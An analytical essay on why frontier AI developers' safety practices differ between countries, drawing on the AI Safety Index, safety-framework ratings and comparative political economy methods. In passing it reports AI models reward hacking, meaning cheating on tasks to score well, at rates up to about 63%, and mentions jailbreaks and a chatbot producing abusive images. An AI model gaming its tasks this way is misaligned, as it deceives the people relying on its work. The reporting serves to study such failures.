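# Why frontier AI developers' safety practices differ between countries: regulation, employee activism and commercial stakes

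## The question and the three explanations

Frontier developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. Only a handful exist, most of them in the United States and China, and they treat the risks of their products quite differently. Some run many tests for dangerous abilities and publish the results with each model, while others publish very little. These differences partly follow national borders. The three competing explanations are the law a company is under, the pressure its employees can exert, and what it stands to gain or lose commercially.

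The answer isn't obvious, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* shows. In the July 2026 edition, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine developers on how they handle risk, and the French company Mistral, the top developer in the European Union, came last. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds that EU rules on frontier AI cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any American state law. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, and *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that lawmakers and lobbyists were still arguing in December over whether Congress should write one. Yet the first three places in the index went to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all American or American-owned.

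If law were the main driver of safety practice, we would expect something closer to the opposite. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, calls the result "European dissonance". But the puzzle concerns only one company, and the same panel also failed an American developer (xAI) and a Chinese one (DeepSeek).

### Who the developers are

Of the nine, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI are American. (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East lists xAI under its newer name, SpaceXAI.) Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai are Chinese, and Mistral is French. Google DeepMind is harder to classify because its headquarters are in London but its parent, Alphabet, is American. It belongs with the American firms on questions about investors and products, but British employment law also matters for what its staff can do without losing their jobs.

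The way the institute chose its nine companies affects the comparison between them. It started from the Arena leaderboard, a public ranking of models, on 11 April 2026, and considered which companies were still investing in new frontier systems. It also required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. This last rule guarantees a European entry even if no European company is level with the leaders, and Mistral is the only European company on the list. A developer some way behind the frontier may have fewer dangerous capabilities to test for and less money for testing. DeepSeek also had no top-ten model at the time, but the institute kept it on the list because of its sustained investment.

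Legislators draw the line differently, usually by the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, or FLOPs). The EU's heaviest duties begin at 10^25 operations. California set its line at 10^26, as does the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported in November that the bill's sponsors were still rewriting it. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI from May 2026, CSIS counted three models above the higher line and about fifteen more between the two. A company whose largest model falls between the lines can therefore be a frontier developer in the EU but not in California.

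### What safety practice consists of

Safety practice means what a developer observably does about risk: testing, safeguards, published results, outside review, and internal authority to stop a release. These practices are easiest to follow in the order they apply to a model.

Before release, staff run dangerous-capability tests to check whether the model can help with a cyberattack, copy itself and operate without human help, or run an influence campaign. Any model will look harmless if it is tested weakly, so evaluators also care about elicitation, meaning how hard the testers tried to draw out the ability. A more expensive method is the human uplift trial, a controlled experiment that measures how much a model increases people's ability to cause real harm.

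A safety framework is a developer's published document naming severe risks, the thresholds at which it will act, and the measures it will take. It is meant to connect test results to decisions, so that if a model can do X, the company won't release it without safeguard Y. In practice, that connection can be weak. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision, and it recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group.

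Developers usually release a model with a system card, a document that reports the model's test results and safeguards. Readers outside the company have to take much of it on trust, so outside testing counts as a separate practice. Independent experts may test the model before release, or may review the company's own tests and say whether they support its conclusions. Some developers also pay bounties to people who find ways around the safeguards.

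Companies also decide whether, when and how to release a model. They can delay it, restrict it to certain customers or switch off some of its abilities. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess it. OpenAI opened it to the public on 9 July.

The last item is whistleblowing channels, which give employees a way to report a safety concern, inside the company or to an authority, and some protection from retaliation if they do. A good written policy isn't enough. The institute's reviewers thought Meta's written policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

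The word "observably" matters in the definition because outsiders see only what companies disclose and, occasionally, what leaks. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing the risks of frontier AI, describes developers' practices as often highly opaque, and the Future of Life Institute concedes that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor safety work. Five of the nine companies answered its survey, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. A developer that tested thoroughly but didn't disclose it would get a bad grade, and outsiders would not know the grade was wrong.

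### Open-weight and closed models

Developers also differ in what they release. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, so it can watch for misuse, block a customer, repair a safeguard, or withdraw the model. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot withdraw it or enforce its safeguards.

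The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that releasing a model's weights is irreversible and that users can remove safeguards more easily from open-weight models than from closed ones. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that monitoring how people use a model is often infeasible once its weights are public. Open-weight models also let people with few resources do research and build products, and the 2026 report puts them less than a year behind the best closed models on prominent benchmarks.

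Releasing open weights is more common in some countries than others, which affects any comparison between them. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of major models, and Mistral has made open weights central to its strategy. Some safety practices are unavailable to a company once it has published a model's weights. One of the institute's indicators concerns protection against fine-tuning (further training by a user) that disables safeguards, which is harder for a developer of open weights to provide. So some of the apparent national difference in care may be a difference in how companies release their products.

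A developer's nationality probably explains only part of the difference in safety practices. A tracker launched by the safety start-up Gray Swan found open-weight models generally easier to manipulate than closed ones, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. It also found wide gaps between American-owned developers, which nationality doesn't explain. In tests for reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

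### Three causal claims

Each explanation needs a specific causal claim and a description of what we would see if that claim were wrong, because "law explains it" and "it's all about money" are too vague to test.

The first explanation is that developers test, publish and hold back because a government requires them to or soon will. The timing offers some evidence for this. As American and EU deadlines approached, five developers published or updated fuller safety frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute. The explanation would be weaker if a developer under broad laws did less than its rivals under limited ones, or if companies had adopted a practice well before any law required it and changed nothing once one did.

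Mistral is a weaker counter-example of that sort than it seems, because the EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the European market, wherever it is based (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024, *Comparative Global AI Regulation*). Anthropic and OpenAI sell in Europe, so the Act can hardly explain a gap between them and Mistral, although it might be enforced differently against each company. American developers also face legal pressure at home, even without a comprehensive federal statute. They are subject to state laws, requests like the one over GPT-5.6, and courts that judge negligence by what counts as reasonable practice. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that this test can give even a voluntary government standard some legal weight.

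The employee explanation is based on the shortage of people who can build these systems. Companies compete hard for them, so staff who object to a project can seriously harm the company by protesting or leaving. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) makes this argument from several cases. The best known is Project Maven, an AI contract between Google and the US Department of Defense that came to light in March 2018. About 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract.

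The sequence fits the claim. Strong public pressure from scarce staff that changed nothing would count against it, as would a change in practice that no staff had pushed for. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, argues that successes have become rarer as companies learned to retaliate and to sign contracts that they can't cancel under pressure from workers. Maven was a dispute about a customer, so it doesn't show that staff can also obtain better testing or a delayed release. Employees' power also has to vary between countries if it is to explain differences between them. Belfield's survey deals mostly with laboratories in the United States and Europe, so it can't settle how Chinese staff compare.

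On the commercial explanation, a developer does as much safety work as it expects to be commercially worthwhile, given its products, customers, rivals and investors. People usually have in mind the discouraging version, in which competition rewards developers that skip slow safety work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach a danger threshold, and the Future of Life Institute notes that some of them cited what competitors might do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the institute's report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

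But commercial stakes can also give developers a reason to make models safer, as when a bank won't buy an unsafe one. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical studies, cites one in which work on making AI systems explain their outputs gained support inside organisations once customers' demand for it became visible.

The commercial explanation can't be tested if it attributes cutting corners to the pursuit of profit and taking care to the pursuit of reputation, because it would then fit any behaviour. Researchers have to work out a company's commercial interest from its products and customers first, then compare it with what the company does. Evidence against the explanation would be companies in similar commercial positions behaving very differently, or a company accepting a clear loss with no visible return. Anthropic may be an example of the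 second, since it lost its Pentagon contract by refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model. Whether it lost money overall depends on how other customers and recruits responded to the refusal, which is hard to measure.

The three explanations also overlap. Regulation can reduce profit through fines, and employee activism can reduce it when a good researcher resigns. If "commercial" covered everything that affects profit, it would include the other two explanations, so here it refers only to the influence of products, customers, rivals and investors.

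### Company practice and law can cause each other

So far the outcome to be explained has been what companies do. Which laws get passed is a second outcome to explain, because the record on frontier AI doesn't support treating law purely as an outside cause of company behavior.

Safety frameworks show why dates matter when judging a law's effect. Leading developers pledged to write them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. More than a year later, in September 2025, California enacted S.B. 53, which requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish such a framework, according to the bill digest at CalMatters. The law may have made the practice harder to drop or extended it to companies that had never adopted it. That effect is smaller than the one someone could infer from looking only at 2026, when the law was in place and companies were publishing frameworks.

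CSIS calls the process a "coevolution" of governments and companies. In the American states it studied, the most demanding bills failed, while more modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats this as a normal route for regulation, which can require all companies to do what the market leaders already do. Companies can also shape a law by getting parts of it removed. Chun and colleagues record that French president Emmanuel Macron openly lobbied for exemptions in the AI Act for open-source providers such as Mistral. If he did so because a French company stood to gain, a commercial interest helped shape the law that the legal explanation starts from.

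### The constant-interest assumption

Many accounts never weigh the commercial explanation because they assume that developers want the same thing everywhere. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes frontier laboratories in general as private companies with an incentive to beat their competitors and gain market share. The Future of Life Institute similarly warns, of all nine companies together, that competition may reward profit over safety. Both statements are reasonable in general, but they cause problems when used to compare countries. If the profit motive is the same in Paris, Hangzhou and San Francisco, it can't explain why companies there behave differently, so people attribute the difference to something else, usually law or staff. The constant-interest assumption is the premise that developers' commercial interests are the same in every country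 or case compared. It confuses wanting profit, which nearly all companies do, with what would actually bring it, which depends on what a company sells and to whom. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), Mistral presents its open-weight models as a way for France to gain sovereignty in AI. A company that sells itself this way profits from giving its weights away, and from rules that let it do so. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so a rule about controlling who uses a model costs it much less. The two companies may want profit equally and still have opposing interests in the same safety rule.

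## How safety practice differs between developers and between countries

The AI Safety Index is one of the few attempts to grade American, Chinese and European developers on one scale. This makes it the obvious source for measuring how much safety practice differs between countries, although its sample of nine companies is very small.

### How the index produces a score

For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators until 3 June 2026. An indicator is a single practice or result, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its safeguards. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for systems that might match or exceed human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Most of the evidence is public, and the rest comes from companies'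 answers to a voluntary 35-question survey.

The seven reviewers gave each company a letter grade in each domain, although not every reviewer graded every domain. They graded against descriptions of each letter grade, so in principle all nine companies could have earned an A. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute converted the letters to numbers on the American scale, where an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0, and averaged them. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so the four indicators on existential safety together count as much as the ten on information sharing.

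| Developer | Parent's country | Model assessed | Score | Grade | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5 | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | Qwen 3.5 Max | 0.87 | D- | No |
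| xAI | United States | Grok 4.1 | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | China | V4 | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 3 | 0.33 | F | No |

The institute's text gives OpenAI a C+ in one place, but its results table gives a C, which fits the score because a C+ starts at 2.3. eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*, an AFP story that NDTV also ran, makes a worse mistake. It lists DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, but Z.ai was fifth and DeepSeek eighth. This also contradicts the story's earlier statement that xAI came seventh, "just ahead of" DeepSeek.

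### What the leading companies do that the others don't

Of the practices behind the grades, testing for dangerous capabilities varies most. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published results on biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend). They described how they had tried to draw out each ability. Anthropic, for example, had nine biologists and two chemists probe Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI compared GPT-5.5's answers to laboratory problems with those of scientists with doctorates. Meta concluded from its tests that Muse Spark, without safeguards, met Meta's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological threats. It released the model after adding safeguards it judged sufficient.

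xAI published results on biology and cyberattacks but nothing on automated AI research. For DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral the institute found no dangerous-capability tests at all. Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in real software, but this was a measure of the model's ability and not part of any risk assessment.

Outside testing also varies between developers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all let outside groups test their models before release, though at different stages. Meta's outside tests finished before the model went into broad use inside the company. OpenAI's finished afterwards, so for a time staff were using a model that outsiders hadn't fully checked. xAI's system card gave no details of outside testing, and Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned none.

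The companies also differ in the bounties they offer. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a prompt that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for one. xAI pays for ordinary security flaws but explicitly excludes the behaviour of its models. The institute found no public bounty programme at Mistral or any of the three Chinese companies.

Even the leading companies have large gaps in their safety practices. None of the nine companies in the index ran a human uplift trial on the model under assessment, though Anthropic had run one on an earlier model. None had independent experts check whether its internal safety evaluations were accurate and well interpreted. These gaps help explain why the highest grade was only a C+.

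### How much of the gap follows national borders

Grouping the companies by their parent's country gives an American mean of 1.78, a Chinese mean of 0.74 and a French score of 0.33. The American scores vary widely. Anthropic scored about four times as high as xAI, which scored below two of the three Chinese companies.

We can compare the two kinds of difference by splitting the variance. The average of all nine scores is 1.27, and the squared distances of the companies' scores from it add up to 5.72. If we replace each company's score with its country's mean and repeat the calculation, the squares add up to 3.05. So 53% of the variance lies between countries, and the other 47% lies within them.

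Nearly all of that 47% comes from differences among the five American companies. The three Chinese scores are close together, and France has only one company, so it has no spread. The result hardly changes if Google DeepMind is counted as British, which makes the share between countries 54%.

So country seems to matter about as much as all other factors combined. But chance would produce part of the 53% share between countries, since randomly sorting the nine scores into groups of five, three and one would still give an average share between groups of 25%. The figure also rises to 80% if xAI is excluded, and an estimate that depends so heavily on one company deserves little confidence.

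France is an even harder case because Mistral is the only example, so the effects of being French can't be separated from the effects of being Mistral. If a second French developer had a grade of C, the country's results would look completely different.

Companies' rankings in the index also change while their country stays the same. Since the winter 2025 edition, Meta has climbed from sixth to fourth and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. Some of this may come from changes in the index, which gained two indicators on safety incidents and military use. xAI failed the domain that contains both, where reviewers criticised it over reports that its Grok chatbot had produced sexual images of minors. Still, national differences can't easily explain why two American companies moved in opposite directions within about half a year.

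The domain scores are more informative than the overall score. The means below come from the published letter grades. They are approximate and probably a little low, because the institute appears to round grades down.

| Domain | Indicators | American mean | Chinese mean | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | 1.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Current harms | 9 | 1.48 | 1.37 | 0.00 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | 1.94 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
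| Existential safety | 4 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | 1.60 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Information sharing | 10 | 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The American companies are well ahead of the Chinese ones in five domains but almost level with them in current harms. That domain depends least on what companies write about themselves, because much of it consists of outside benchmarks of how models behave. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got a C- there, well above Meta and xAI. Much of the gap between American and Chinese developers may therefore be in testing and documentation, with a much smaller difference in how their models behave in ordinary use.

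There are two reasons to be cautious about this. The domain also covers lawsuits and reported incidents, and American companies may attract more of the English-language reporting that reviewers are likely to see. Ordinary safety benchmarks also don't show whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. In any case, the domain doesn't improve Mistral's results, since Mistral failed there too.

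### Open-weight and closed flagships

The nine flagships can also be grouped by whether their weights are open. If the five American flagships are closed and the other four are open-weight, the closed group averages 1.78 and the open group 0.64, and 51% of the variance lies between the two groups. Grouping by country accounts for only slightly more of the variance, even though it uses three groups.

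The two results are close because the only change between the two groupings is that Mistral joins the Chinese companies. Researchers call it confounding when two possible causes vary together, so that we can't tell from the data which one produced the outcome. These scores support the conclusion that American developers are more careful about as well as they support the conclusion that developers of closed models are.

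To separate the effect of country from that of openness, we would need a closed flagship model from outside the United States or an open one from inside it. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max, which the reviewers graded, may be the former. NDTV describes all three Chinese developers as makers of open models, which is true of many Alibaba models but probably not of this one. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, Alibaba offered its Max models only through its own chat app and an API from January 2025 until it released Qwen3.8-Max's weights. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* likewise describes Alibaba's top-tier models since late 2025 as closed. Qwen 3.5 Max falls within that period.

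Alibaba's best model at the time was not open, but it could understandably be mistaken for an open one because the company is known for open models. Alibaba released an open model of the same generation, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, and Thorbecke notes in *Why China can't quit 'open' AI* that the Qwen family accounts for more than half of open-model downloads worldwide.

Moving Alibaba Cloud to the closed group cuts the share of variance between open and closed developers from 51% to about 40%. It also allows a direct comparison between two Chinese companies. Alibaba Cloud, whose flagship model is closed, scored 0.87, and Z.ai, whose flagship is open, scored 0.88. If keeping the weights private made a company much more careful, we would expect Alibaba Cloud to score well above Z.ai. This is some evidence that country matters more than openness, but it is only one pair of companies, and Alibaba releases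 so many open models that its safety work may not depend on whether its flagship is open.

The labels also go out of date quickly. The Indian Express' *Alibaba unveils Qwen 3.8 Max days after Kimi K3* (2026) reported in July 2026 that Alibaba had promised to release the model's weights, which it then did. In November Alibaba withheld the weights of its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* describes how Z.ai launched a closed model, GLM-5-Turbo, in the spring, although the institute assessed the ordinary GLM-5.

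Openness is also a matter of degree. Users can download Mistral Large 3, but the European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open such models are, called the family it belongs to "lightweight on openness". The 51% and 40% figures also rest on the assumption that Muse Spark and Grok 4.1 were closed, as the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were.

### How far to trust the grades

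Mistral disputes its result. It told AFP that the institute's framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to eNCA. The objection is fair for a few indicators, such as the one on protecting safeguards from fine-tuning.

But the objection doesn't apply to most of the criteria Mistral failed. A developer of open models can still test them before release, publish a safety framework and give its staff a way to report concerns. The case for testing first is arguably stronger for open models, because the company can't withdraw them after release. DeepSeek and Z.ai release open weights too, and both scored higher than Mistral. Reviewers also found that Mistral and DeepSeek did much worse than the other companies on safety benchmarks, which anyone can run on an open model without the developer's cooperation.

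The survey is a bigger problem for the index. The four companies that didn't answer it all rank in the bottom five. Whether a company answered accounts for 61% of the variance among the nine, more than country or openness does. One indicator directly rewards companies for answering. The survey also let those that answered describe practices they hadn't published, such as how much access outside testers had.

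Companies with more to show are probably more willing to answer the questionnaire, so a link between answering and a good grade does not mean that answering raises the grade. Z.ai gained no visible advantage over Alibaba Cloud by answering. Mistral also had opportunities to put its case. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP that his organisation had contacted the company "many, many times".

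How much a company publishes affects its grades well beyond the survey. The Future of Life Institute can't verify what companies say about themselves and assumes their official reports are true, so a developer with a large policy team and good technical writers has an advantage. This could widen the gap between American and Chinese companies. The institute tried to correct for this by giving reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation, so that they wouldn't judge Chinese companies purely by the American habit of publishing voluntary commitments, but it's unclear whether that was enough.

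The institute isn't neutral either. It campaigns on AI risk, and its index includes some of its views. One indicator gives credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. A company that tests its models thoroughly could still lose marks because it thinks such a ban would be a mistake. The effect is probably small. This indicator and the one on answering the survey are both among the ten indicators for information sharing. If reviewers weighed those ten equally, the two would make up a thirtieth of the overall score, which is too little to explain Anthropic's 2.33-point lead over Mistral.

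The index is also hard to use for testing explanations, because some of its indicators measure the proposed causes. Companies get credit for their position on safety legislation and for signing the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code they can use to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. They also get credit for protecting whistleblowers, which affects how much pressure employees can exert. If a study found that companies under more legal pressure scored higher, part of that result would come from how the index is built. A safer outcome to study would be a single practice, such as whether a company published dangerous-capability tests for a given model.

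### Two other measures

A narrower, more detailed rating partly supports these findings. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a score, supporting quotations and reasoning for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, so readers can see exactly where they disagree.

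Anthropic again scored highest, with only 34%. The median was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal without inventing anything new. The gap was largest in governance, where a company following the best practices would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, but the median score on that item was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

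These ratings are a limited check on the national gap. Stelling and colleagues could only grade companies that had published a framework, and according to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai have not. Their ratings therefore omit the four companies that matter most for a comparison between countries. We should also expect the two sets of ratings to agree to some extent, because they aren't independent. Stelling and her colleagues worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, and the institute took its indicators for safety frameworks and some of its evidence from SaferAI, although its own reviewers did the grading. Finally, Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, so a high score from them doesn't show that a company keeps its commitments.

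*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers products instead of companies. It uses public information up to the end of 2025 to document 30 AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks such as booking travel or editing files with little supervision. American companies made 21 of the agents and Chinese companies made five. Only one of the five Chinese agents had a published safety framework, and only one had documented compliance with a recognised standard, such as one for information security. Of the other 25 agents, 14 had a published safety framework and 24 had documented compliance with a standard.

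The difference is large, and the researchers who found it had no connection to the institute's grades. Two native Chinese speakers checked the results for frameworks available only in Mandarin, which makes a simple language error less likely. Still, five agents are a small group, and Staufer and colleagues warn that Chinese companies may comply with standards without documenting it publicly. Their index also doesn't help explain the European puzzle, because none of the 30 agents came from a French company.

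Differences within the United States are large here as well. The researchers found public information on all eight of their safety items for Anthropic's Claude Code. For Comet, a browser agent from the American company Perplexity, they found no safety evaluations of the agent itself and no outside testing, even though it runs with very little human involvement. Of the 30 agents, 25 had no published results from internal safety tests, so most American products lacked them too.

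Staufer and colleagues credit only one Chinese company, Z.ai, with a safety framework, but the Future of Life Institute lists Z.ai as having none. Both may be right, because they define a framework differently. Staufer and colleagues accept general documents about responsible AI, such as Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, while the institute expects thresholds for severe risks, with measures tied to them. Staufer and colleagues therefore find a framework behind one of the five Chinese agents, and the institute finds that none of the three Chinese developers in its index has published one.

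## How comparative political economy tests a claim about causes

Nine developers in three countries are too few for most statistical methods, and they differ in many ways at once. Comparative political economy, the field that studies how politics and markets interact in different countries, has always had this problem. Its researchers can't rerun the 1930s with different labour laws, so they look for comparisons that can partly substitute for an experiment.

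### Mill's methods and the most similar cases

The philosopher John Stuart Mill described the basic comparisons in *A System of Logic* (1843). In the method of agreement, a researcher collects cases with the same outcome and looks for a circumstance they share. If they share only one, it is probably the cause. In the method of difference, the researcher compares a case that has the outcome with one that lacks it. If the two differ in only one circumstance, that circumstance is the cause or an essential part of it.

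The method of agreement is mostly useful for ruling out possible causes. The Future of Life Institute found no dangerous-capability tests at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. Being Chinese can't be a necessary condition for skipping these tests, because Mistral is French. But all three companies have their headquarters outside the United States, have published the weights of major models, and didn't answer the institute's survey. The method can't show which of these shared traits, if any, is the cause. It also assumes that the outcome has the same cause each time, which Mill recognised as a weakness. DeepSeek might skip the tests because no customer asks for them and Mistral because it can't afford them, in which case there is no common cause.

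Anthropic and xAI illustrate Mill's method of difference. Both are American and face mostly the same laws, yet Anthropic did far better than xAI in the AI Safety Index, so national law probably doesn't explain the gap. Finding the cause is harder, because the method only works if the companies differ in one respect, and these two have different customers, staff, owners and products.

Mill thought this requirement made the method hopeless for politics. His example was whether trade restrictions make a country richer. A test would need two countries identical except for their trade policy, and he argued that no such pair could exist, since countries alike in everything else would have chosen the same trade policy. Comparisons of AI law have the same problem, because the reasons the EU passed a broad AI statute and the United States didn't may also affect what developers do.

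Researchers usually settle for an approximation, which Adam Przeworski and Henry Teune described in *The Logic of Comparative Social Inquiry* (1970) as the "most similar systems" design. Researchers choose countries that share as many features as possible, because a shared feature can't explain a difference between them. Przeworski and Teune had reservations about the design because even very similar countries differ in more ways than a researcher has cases to check. Canada and the United States would be a natural pair for frontier AI. Stelling and colleagues rated Anthropic's safety framework far above that of the Canadian developer Cohere, but Cohere is also much smaller, so the gap has at least two possible explanations, country and company size.

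### The argument from constant interests

The constant-interest assumption is an attempt to shorten the list of explanations by removing one of them in advance. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. A factor that does not vary between cases cannot explain a difference between them.
2. Developers' commercial interests do not vary between countries.
3. So something else explains why their safety practices differ.

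The argument is valid and its first premise is almost self-evident, but a constant factor can still affect how strongly other factors work. Fines presumably change developers' behavior because developers want to keep their money, so a researcher couldn't assume that the same fine would have the same effect on a government laboratory.

Most of the doubt is about the second premise. If it is false, the conclusion could still be true, and law might still explain the whole difference, but the argument would no longer give us a reason to believe so. Even if the premise is true, the conclusion is only that "something else" explains the difference. To conclude that regulation explains it, we need another premise, that nothing else varies either, including what employees can do.

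If the second premise is false and commercial interest differs between countries, researchers who treat it as constant will also get the size of the law's effect wrong, and sometimes its direction.

### How an omitted cause distorts the estimate

Suppose that safety practice depends on regulation and on customers' demand for assurance, meaning evidence that a model is safe to use. All the numbers in this example are invented:

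practice = 1 × regulation + 2 × demand

Country A has regulation of 1 and demand of 0.2, so practice there is 1 + (2 × 0.2) = 1.4. Country B has no regulation and demand of 0.6, so practice there is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. A researcher who assumes that demand is the same in both countries attributes the 0.2 difference in practice to the extra unit of regulation in A. The true effect of that regulation is 1.0, but weaker demand in A offsets 0.8 of it.

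Changing the demand figures while keeping everything else the same gives very different results:

| Demand in A | Demand in B | Practice in A | Practice in B | Apparent effect of regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 |

The researcher gets the right answer only in the first row, where demand really is constant. In the third row, regulation seems to make practice worse, and in the last row, the researcher credits regulation with an effect that customers caused.

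Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. In general, suppose the true relation is

practice = β × regulation + γ × demand + other influences

and the other influences are unrelated to regulation. A study that leaves out demand will then, on average, estimate the effect of regulation as

β + γ × δ, where δ = Cov(regulation, demand) / Var(regulation)

The first term, β, is the true effect, and γ × δ is the bias. The covariance (Cov) measures how much regulation and demand move together, and the variance (Var) measures how widely regulation varies. Their ratio, δ, is the average change in demand per extra unit of regulation. With two countries, δ is the gap in demand divided by the gap in regulation. In the original example that is (0.2 − 0.6) / (1 − 0) = −0.4, so the bias is 2 × −0.4 = −0.8 and the estimate is 0.2.

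The bias disappears if demand has no effect on practice (γ = 0) or no relation to regulation (δ = 0). The constant-interest assumption is therefore stricter than necessary, because interests can vary as long as they don't vary with the law. In a sample of a hundred countries, the two might be roughly uncorrelated by chance, but with two or three countries, almost any difference in demand will coincide with the difference in law.

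Including a measure of demand in the calculation helps, but it can cause a different error if the law itself creates demand, for example by requiring banks to buy only models that an outsider has audited. If each unit of regulation adds 0.3 to demand, the full effect of regulation is the direct effect of 1 plus 2 × 0.3 through demand, or 1.6. A researcher who held demand fixed would report 1.0 and miss the 0.6 that comes through demand.

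### Why positions are a poor guide to interests

To include commercial interest, a researcher has to measure it. The easiest way is to look at what companies ask for, but a company's position can differ from its interest for tactical reasons. Political scientists have debated this problem for decades in the case of American employers and the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's reform programme of the 1930s.

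The Social Security Act of 1935 created a national system of old-age insurance and, in effect, compelled the states to run unemployment insurance. Employers paid part of the cost through payroll taxes. A few prominent businessmen supported the Act at the time, and many more later accepted it. The question is whether that support helps explain why the Act passed.

The political scientist Peter Swenson thinks it does. In *Varieties of Capitalist Interests* (2004), he points out that the Democrats who passed these landmark reforms depended on capitalists for their financing, which is odd if the reforms were a defeat for capital. He suggests that large firms already paying for pensions and other benefits could gain by handing the cost to the state, because smaller competitors without such plans would then have to pay too. He accepts that much of business opposed the Act in 1935 and that the pressure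 for reform came from other groups, but he argues that reformers designed it so that important employers would come to support it once it was law.

Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, reply that the support was mostly tactical. They place all possible policies on a line, with reformers preferring one end and employers the other. At any moment the government is seriously considering only a few neighbouring options. If all of these lie near the reformers' end, an employer will back the mildest one, even though it would rather have none of them. Someone who looks only at the final vote will count that employer as a supporter.

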